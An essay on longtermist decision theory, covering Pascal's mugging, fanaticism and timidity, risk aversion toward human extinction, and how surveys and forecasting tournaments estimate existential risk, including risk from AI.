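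The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). His money is worth about one happy day to him, and he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. So his expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days.

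Pascal can't find a mistake in the mugger's argument, so he gives up his wallet. Naming a smaller probability at the start wouldn't have helped him, since the mugger could have promised more.

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. On the formal theories of probability Yudkowsky had in mind, a hypothesis becomes less likely as its shortest description gets longer. But a few symbols can name a number far too long to write out, so making the threat bigger can raise the stakes much faster than it lowers the probability. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such a theory would pay the stranger, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

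Bostrom's 2013 calculation has the same form. He assumes a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² lives and a cut in risk of 10⁻²⁰, so the chance that the cut leads to those lives is 10⁻²². This is a millionth of the chance Pascal gives the mugger. Bostrom knew about the problem, and he also lists extremely small chances as an unresolved issue in his footnote on infinite values.

One important difference is that nobody has any evidence that paying the mugger would help, whereas people know how tracking an asteroid could prevent a collision. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the mugger might kill the people even if he got the money. Yudkowsky had already considered the reply that the possibilities cancel out. He thought it failed unless they cancel exactly, because even a minute difference would be enormous once multiplied by the number of people at stake. *Probabilities Small Enough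 To Ignore* criticizes the use of the name "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with a low probability and huge stakes. That's a fair criticism, but it doesn't explain when a probability is too low to act on.

### Two ways to refuse the mugger

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal hands his wallet to a mugger who promises him a vast number of happy days in return, though Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. Pascal could have refused by ignoring very small probabilities, or by denying that any number of happy days could be valuable enough to make up for such a small chance of getting them.

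The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, name the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent supporters. Smith's argument is that people have limited time and can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision. Any rule for making decisions must therefore tolerate small errors, including the rule that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that the new rule would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore a chance of one in a million, they may also ignore two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. (In the version Smith seems to prefer, the threshold is lower than the chance of the least likely outcome whenever the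 number of outcomes is finite, so it wouldn't protect Pascal.)

Monton argues that maximizing expected value gives good results on average if people repeat the same gamble often enough, but that nobody lives long enough to do this with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of success. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for selfish choices. But he replies that in moral choices, a great many people are taking separate gambles to improve the same world, so the results can average out across all of them.

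The reply works for malaria but much less well for extinction, because humanity has only one future. If all 8 billion people each cut the risk by 10⁻²⁰, the total reduction would be less than one in ten billion, and together they would almost certainly make no difference. Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, but it would be strange for a donor to rely on that.

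A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as a single outcome. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of giving someone ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, and a person who ignored every one of them would see no benefit in the treatment. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by applying the threshold only to the best and worst possible outcomes. With a threshold of one in 100,000, people would ignore the best outcomes if their combined probability was below that, except to break ties, and would treat the worst outcomes the same way.

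The repaired rule still has odd results near the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one good life that falls just above it. The rule also doesn't exclude all long shots. If value has no upper limit, then for any finite benefit that is certain, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is better.

Capping value avoids the need for a threshold, since a low enough cap makes Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ cut almost worthless. But then the value of helping people depends on how many good lives exist elsewhere. As an example of a cap, suppose that *n* good lives are worth

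*n* × *T* ÷ (*n* + *T*),

where *T* is a trillion. If nobody else exists, a billion good lives are worth almost a billion. If 99 trillion good lives already exist in distant galaxies, adding the same billion is worth only 100,000. It's hard to believe that helping the poor on Earth matters so much less because aliens are happy.

A cap can also lead to extreme caution when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two gambles on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the cap, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

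### Fifty thousand good trades

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large good. Few people find it appealing at first. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill count it among the strongest objections to strong longtermism. Beckstead and Thomas, who call it recklessness, reach it through a series of small steps that each seem worth taking.

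In one thought experiment, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years. The man accepts, and the devil then offers a chance of 0.999², or about 99.8%, of 100 years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
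| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about one half |
| 18,400 | 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰ | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 46,000 | 10⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰ | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

After 50,000 trades, the man will almost certainly die that night. Every trade seemed good, but trading the first ticket for the last seems mad.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be fanatical, so that a series of trades, each for a much larger prize at a slightly lower probability, is worth making even when it ends with a tiny chance of a vast prize. It may be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or it may break the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

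Timidity can be hard to accept even if it rules out trades only when the prize is already enormous. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It could be changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of wins a fault means that only 999 are saved. That looks like an excellent change. The next change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved after a fault to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a win usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, but after a fault it saves nobody. The chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%, and some timid theories would imply that this drop outweighs all the extra lives. Anyone who accepts such a theory has to reject at least one change that multiplies the lives saved by ten in 99% of wins and saves one fewer person in the rest.

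Wilkinson's main argument depends on uncertainty about the distant past. Suppose someone thinks that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving any number of lives. They also don't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, which affects the total value of the world. The sure rescue brings that total up to a given level only if everything else falls short of it by one life or less. The long shot has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of doing so even if everything else falls far short.

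If the uncertainty about the past is wide enough, the long shot gives at least as good a chance as the sure rescue of reaching any given level of total value. Almost everyone accepts that such an option is better, a principle called stochastic dominance, so this person should take the long shot. But if archaeologists found out exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, the uncertainty would disappear, and whatever they had found, the person would go back to thinking the long shot was no better. Wilkinson finds it irrational to make a choice while knowing that any further evidence would count against it.

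The uncertainty has to be very wide. For one family of bell-shaped distributions with fat tails, its width must be at least the sure gain divided by the small probability, which is 10²⁰ lives here. Nobody is that uncertain about ancient India. But Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that people should be uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets for the same reasoning to apply to chances of one in a billion, and probably to much smaller ones. If Tarsney is right, even people who reject fanaticism have a reason to act on Bostrom's probability of 10⁻⁸, though perhaps not on his 10⁻²⁰.

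Fanaticism leads to strange conclusions too. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and saves 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any of its possible outcomes, so someone who had just saved a million people with it should wish to undo the rescue and toss again.

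A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Wilkinson compares spending $2,000 to save a child from malaria with spending it on research into computers made of an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives, and Wilkinson accepts that it is the better choice even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. On this view, the 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's calculations hardly matter. Preventing extinction might still come first, but only because somebody has to survive to create the infinite good.

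Wilkinson argues that people shouldn't trust their discomfort with such conclusions, because they are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. These findings are a good reason not to ignore a 1% chance, but they give little support to acting on a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

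Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds the deeper problem that the principles used to defend fanaticism conflict with it. One of these principles is that distant lives nobody can affect shouldn't change which option is better here. Call the coin gamble above W, and let X and Y be gambles with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than X or Y. So W here and another W in a distant galaxy should together be better than X here and Y there.

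But suppose that a second coin decides how X and Y turn out. If it lands heads, X saves one life and Y saves one fewer than twice the number W saves. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, yet together they always save exactly as many lives as the two copies of W. So the two copies can't be better. If only the number of lives matters, and there is no limit to that number, the principle about distant lives must be false.

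Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley has an even more serious problem. It assumes that one option can't be better than another if, whatever people learned, it would be no better. Russell shows that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Weaker versions of both principles can still support fanaticism, and Russell says he doesn't know whether it is true. His result removes much of the reason to accept fanaticism, but it doesn't make timidity more attractive.

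In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk gives a simpler argument for acting on tiny probabilities. A rescue boat can either go to a small island with one person on it, which it is certain to reach, or try for a larger island with four people, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. If nobody knows who is on which island, each of the five has a 3-in-15 chance of survival if the boat goes to the small island and a 4-in-15 chance if it tries for the large one. Everyone's chances are better with the large island, and it shouldn't matter who is where. The same reasoning works for any probability, however small, if the large island has enough people.

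This is the most persuasive argument for acting on long shots to save lives, but it applies only to people who will otherwise die. A 10⁻⁸ cut in the risk of extinction saves only about 80 of them on average. The argument doesn't cover the rest of Bostrom's 100 million, who will never exist if humanity dies out.

Kowalczyk also explains why people can reasonably hesitate over a particular long shot even if fanaticism is true. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be wrong by only one in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the expected number of lives saved could be from 0.25 to 2.25, so nobody could be confident that the donation was better than saving one person for certain.

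### Large risks and small contributions

Many people who work on existential risk would say this problem doesn't apply to their work, because the risks aren't tiny. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10% to 20% for this century were fairly typical. If those estimates are roughly right, the case for preventing extinction doesn't rest on a tiny probability, as the case for paying Pascal's mugger does, any more than the case for treating a serious illness does.

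However, one person may be able to do little about even a large risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻⁵. A foundation that gives $30 million therefore lowers it by 3 × 10⁻⁷. A donor who gives $1,000 lowers it by 10⁻¹¹, and so will almost certainly make no difference, even if the risk is 20%.

People often act on small chances in ordinary life. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough who stays away from her mother's birthday party. She probably has an allergy, but she might have COVID-19 and infect her grandfather. People also accept small risks when avoiding them would mean giving up too much. Francis points out in *Summary* that it would be unreasonable to go without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops.

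Seat belts involve much smaller probabilities. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that an American has roughly a one-in-800 chance of dying in a car accident over ten years. For someone who makes two trips a day, that is about one in six million per trip. If a seat belt halves the risk, wearing it on one trip has a little under a 10⁻⁷ chance of saving the person's life. That is about ten times Bostrom's 10⁻⁸, and most people think wearing a seat belt is worth the trouble.

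Voting is similar. Suppose a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is $3,000, a good return on an hour's effort.

In both examples, the small chances add up to something substantial, because a driver makes thousands of trips and millions of voters together choose the government. The same is true of donors to a large programme. If 400 million people gave $1,000 each, they could pay for Shulman and Thornley's whole package, which would save, on average, about 5 million people now alive. Each donor would lower the risk by only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². If every donor followed a rule of ignoring effects that small, nobody would give and the expected 5 million lives would not be saved.

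A threshold for unlikely outcomes, such as Beckstead and Thomas's repaired version, doesn't have this problem. The mugger's gift remains extremely unlikely even if Pascal pays, so he can ignore it. But a long future for humanity may already be fairly likely. If its probability is 80%, raising that by 10⁻⁸ is a small change in the probability of a likely outcome, and the threshold doesn't exclude it. According to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen also defends longtermism against the objection that people should ignore small probabilities.

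This answer works only if a very long future is likely enough to pass the threshold. A 1% chance of a time of perils would pass a threshold of one in 100,000, but the 10⁻¹⁵ chance that Thorstad mentions would not. Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk could also pass, since he gives the computer scenario a 1% chance. In practice, though, no known group of acts has effects that are this small individually but sizeable together, and nobody could tell whether an act lowered the risk by 10⁻²⁰ or raised it by the same amount.

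### When caution favours extinction

If extinction is the worst thing that could happen, aversion to risk strengthens the case for preventing it, as it does the case for insuring a house. But a future full of misery could be worse, and humanity has to survive for that to happen, so aversion to risk may not favour preventing extinction.

Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that efforts to secure a long and happy future also raise the chance of a long and miserable one, even if by less, because they may make the future long without making it happy. Someone who maximizes expected value will still favor these efforts if the extra expected happiness outweighs the extra expected misery. But a risk-averse person gives more weight to the worse outcomes, and may therefore prefer extinction.

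The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk makes this precise. The value of a gamble is the value of its worst outcome plus the value of each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse person, the weight is smaller than the probability. A simple choice is to square the probability, so that a 70% chance gets a weight of 0.49.

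Suppose that extinction is worth 0, and that survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40. On Buchak's theory, the worst outcome is −100 and the possible improvement is 200, so survival scores

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2.

That is slightly below extinction. The table shows how the result depends on the numbers.

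| Chance of a good future | Value if good | Value if bad | Expected value | Score with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +100 | −100 | +40 | −2 |
| 75% | +100 | −100 | +50 | +12.5 |
| 70% | +100 | −50 | +55 | +23.5 |
| 95% | +100 | −1,000 | +45 | −7.25 |

If the good and bad futures are equally large, survival beats extinction when the chance of a good one is above about 71%, compared with 50% under expected value. The last row is more worrying, because there a 5% chance of something terrible is enough to make extinction preferable.

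Risk aversion of this kind doesn't by itself prevent fanaticism. Squaring the mugger's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ gives a weight of 10⁻³², so Pascal can refuse the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days, but the mugger can still persuade him by offering a large enough reward. Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit.

Pettigrew's *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* argues that morality requires people to be risk-averse. One possible reason is that a choice affecting many people should respect their attitudes to risk, especially those of the most cautious. That sounds right when a doctor chooses a treatment for a patient. The non-identity problem makes it much harder to apply to the far future, because there is no fixed group of future people whose attitudes we have to respect. People could also be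 cautious when imposing risks on others without being as cautious as the squared probabilities require.

Another reply is that nobody can choose between certain survival and certain extinction. Suppose there is already a 20% chance of extinction, and survival has the same 70% chance of going well as before. This prospect scores −10.9 on Buchak's theory, and cutting the risk of extinction to 19% raises the score to about −10.5. So a person who would choose certain extinction over certain survival should still support this small reduction in risk, because squaring gives extra weight to increases in a probability that is already high. But if survival has only a 55% chance of going well, the same cut lowers the score, even though the cut has positive expected value. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends on the starting risk as well as on how cautious people should be.

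Survival also leaves humanity able to change its mind. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that humanity should ideally have the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that it chooses to after long and careful thought. If people could end half of the bad futures in the example before much harm was done, survival would have a 70% chance of +100, a 15% chance of 0 and a 15% chance of −100. Its score would rise from −2 to about +21. This is a strong reason to wait, but it may not help in the worst cases, because a tyranny that makes most people miserable is unlikely to let them decide whether humanity continues.

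Pettigrew expects many readers to reject the argument's moral assumptions because of the conclusion they lead to, and he is agnostic about what to conclude. A person can accept the calculation and still think it wrong to kill people, or let them die, to prevent a bad future. But that doesn't settle whether to spend money on making the future longer. A cautious person would do better to spend it on making the future good rather than bad, since moving five percentage points of probability from the bad future to the good one in the first row of the table raises survival's score from −2 to +12.5.

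### Whether the future would be good on balance

Pettigrew's argument relies on risk aversion and needs only a modest chance of a terrible future. But if the future would be bad on average, even someone with no aversion to risk should stop trying to prevent extinction. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, which has some support, since people try to improve their lives and hardly anyone seeks misery for its own sake.

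The weakness in this argument is that the people who shape the future may not be the ones who suffer in it. Animals have no say in how people treat them, and conscious computer programs might have none either. A civilisation could be very pleasant for its rulers and still contain far more misery than happiness.

*questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* replies to a post by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. It gives reasons why the value could be negative, and says much depends on how humanity dies out. A disease that killed only people would leave wild animals suffering with nobody to help them, while a disaster that killed all life on Earth would end that suffering. Bostrom mentions that humanity might relieve the suffering of wild animals, which would be a reason to want humanity to survive. But people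 could also spread wild animals to other planets, and nobody knows which is more likely.

The answer also depends on how happiness and misery compare. Suppose good lives can never be worth more than a trillion in total, but bad lives count without limit. A future of 10¹⁶ lives with a 99% chance of being happy and a 1% chance of being miserable then has an expected value of

0.99 × 10¹² − 0.01 × 10¹⁶ ≈ −99 trillion lives.

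A limit on value that applies only to happiness therefore protects Pascal from the mugger's promises but makes a large future look terrible. Russell finds that, given several plausible principles, including that fixed facts about the past shouldn't affect which option is better, a theory that isn't fanatical about good outcomes has to be fanatical about bad ones. Limiting how much misery counts as well would solve the problem in this example, but Beckstead and Thomas find that even harder to accept, because another year of suffering seems no less bad when it follows many others.

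## How well extinction risk and its reduction can be estimated

Bostrom's calculations assume a reduction in the risk of extinction. A donor or a government has to estimate that reduction, which means estimating how large the risk is and, usually harder, how much of it a project would remove.

Human extinction has never happened, so its probability can't be estimated by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Most of the suspected causes are also less than a century old. Even 80 years without a full-scale nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If the chance of such a war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of avoiding one for that long, compared with 92% if it had been 0.1% a year. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, yet the chance of war over a century is 63% at the higher rate and less than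 10% at the lower.

### What a probability of extinction means

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is giving a subjective probability, a measure of their confidence given the evidence they have. They expect extinction about as strongly as they would expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people have to base their decisions on such probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the same view with the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. As with extinction, the engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to go ahead.

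A forecaster's subjective probabilities are good if, for example, it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored this way, because nobody will be left to score them if it happens, and if it doesn't, 1% and 20% will both look reasonable. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, raises a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. This is a good reason not to treat "10%" as a measurement. But refusing to give a number doesn't avoid guesswork, since a government that spends nothing on a danger is also acting on a guess about it.

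### Why survival is weak evidence of safety

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If natural disasters had a one-in-10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of lasting this long would be about 10⁻¹³. Survivorship bias weakens the inference that the natural risk must be far lower, because people could only ever find themselves with a record of survival, however dangerous their history had been.

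How much a species can infer about its safety from having survived depends on what it already believed about the risks. Suppose 1,000 intelligent species live on dangerous planets, where 90% die out early, and 1,000 live on safe planets, where 1% do. Then 100 survive on the dangerous planets and 990 on the safe ones, so a survivor that knew about both groups could reasonably bet that its planet was safe. But if all 2,000 species lived on dangerous planets, 200 would survive, and any that inferred they were safe would be wrong. Philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence.

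Extinction risk is better estimated from evidence that would look the same whether or not humans had survived, such as craters on the Moon or the number of asteroids near Earth. Such evidence exists only for natural dangers, which most researchers think are smaller than human-made ones.

### When a calculation may be wrong

Scientists can calculate a few risks from physical theory, and the results are often reassuringly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

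P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and thinks that even then disaster would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The risk is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is mistaken. A lower figure in the report would barely change this estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula still gives about one in a million.

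One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance that a scientific argument is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Bostrom's 2013 paper, as published, gave a result that was too small by a factor of ten billion.

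Any estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to defend. A mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless doesn't make a harmful black hole likely. If that chance is one in a billion, the total barely differs from the report's figure. So the formula gives a reason not to take 10⁻⁴⁰ literally, but it doesn't provide a replacement estimate.

A second, independent argument helps more than making the first more precise. For colliders, one such argument is that cosmic rays already produce natural collisions with far more energy. If each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and on the other assumptions above the risk falls to about two in a billion. The arguments must be independent, because two calculations based on the same mistaken theory would both be wrong.

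Model error mostly matters for very low estimates, because they can be far too low but only slightly too high. An estimate of 10% could be wrong in either direction, so this argument doesn't support the view that the risk from AI is high.

### Estimates of the danger

The best-known older figures are mostly personal judgements. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he didn't say by when. Thorstad collects three others. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by the end of this century, Ord gave his one in six, and an informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks produced a median of 19%. People who write books about catastrophe or attend conferences on it are more likely than others to think it probable.

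The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. It used this rate to discount future benefits because people might not be alive to enjoy them. The review did not derive the rate by studying each danger separately.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in particular dangers. Over several months they made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction, which the tournament defined as a population of 5,000 or fewer. The experts' medians were 20% and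 6%.

Months of discussion did little to close the gap. In a later project with 22 people, those worried about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Dropout may explain part of the difference in the tournament. About half of the experts left, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

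*How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) sides with the superforecasters because of their better track record, but the first check on the tournament doesn't support that reason. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

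The superforecasters and experts made different mistakes, though. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, especially the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median expert had expected 0.6 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

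The forecasters who were most accurate on the short-range questions were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate, so short-range accuracy doesn't show whether to give more weight to the higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

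### Recent forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel on AI, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance that it will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause at 15%. The threshold for these forecasts is hundreds of millions of deaths, so extinction would be less likely.

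In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided that problem by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and existential threats were not the main answer. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about something that is already happening.

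Estimates depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. In 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

| Whose estimate | How they made it | Outcome | Probability |
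|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Personal judgement | Existential disaster, no date | At least 25% |
| Stern Review, 2006 | Assumption for discounting | Extinction within a century | 9.5% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Informal poll | Extinction by 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Personal judgement of each risk | Existential catastrophe within a century | About 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
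| Experts, 2022 | Tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Survey | Extinction or disempowerment by AI, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Forecasting panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single extinction probability can mislead unless its time horizon, assumptions and exact outcome are clear. The rows of the table differ in all three. The warning applies even more to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had over a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, an amount of damage that a single severe hurricane can cause.

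A figure of 10% is now often cited for the risk that AI will kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% a reasonable estimate but adds that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

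Agreement on a number is good evidence only if people reached it independently. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey question and got about 10%. Kauk points out that their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts. People who have read the same polls may also be repeating what they read.

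Estimates of extinction risk differ widely, but less than some other estimates in this debate. A project that removes a hundredth of the risk saves 800,000 living people on average if the risk is 1%, and about 13 million if it is one in six. Those results differ by a factor of 17, while Bostrom's estimates of the number of future lives differ by a factor of 10³⁶. It is much harder to estimate whether a project really removes a hundredth of the risk.

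### What a project would change

Extinction risk is easiest to estimate for asteroids, because astronomers can count them, calculate their orbits and work out how often one should hit the Earth. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and that extinction would probably take a bigger one. Ord and colleagues cite a yearly chance of about one in a billion for a large impact. The two rates differ by a factor of 2,000, so the estimated risk depends heavily on how big an asteroid has to be to kill everyone.

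Jason Matheny worked through an example in 2007. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century, and a $20 billion system of detection and deflection that would halve it. If 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, the system saves

10¹⁰ × 1.6 × 10⁶ × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 8 × 10⁹

years of life on average, at $2.50 each.

Greaves and MacAskill estimated a similarly low cost for the early asteroid surveys, and Thorstad quotes their figure as fourteen cents per life saved. That cost depends heavily on the number of future people. On the figures in their 2021 paper, it rises to $2,000 if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, with the astronomical estimates unchanged.

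An asteroid survey saves lives only if an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, the survey finds it in time, and somebody deflects it. People can study each step separately, and the survey itself is very unlikely to increase the chance of an impact.

The effect of spending on pandemic risk is mostly a guess, although people can test whether a mask filters out a virus. For AI, people disagree about whether some projects help at all. *Should you go with your best guess?* considers someone who wants to know whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk or backfire. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, but it might also let less careful developers take the lead. If the two effects are about equally likely and equally large, the campaign's expected effect is close to zero, and a small change in either estimate can make it positive or negative.

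### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think this problem affects nearly everything people do. Lenman (2000) argued that if consequences matter, all of them matter, including those in the distant future, and that people have no idea what most of them will be. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells the story of a priest said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives a more ordinary example, in which someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child some of them conceive that day. The different child grows up, does different things and affects who else is born. These effects don't fade over time, and they are far bigger than the benefit to the old lady.

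The effects of an action are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically end up about 80 units from zero. So nobody can know whether helping an old lady made the world better.

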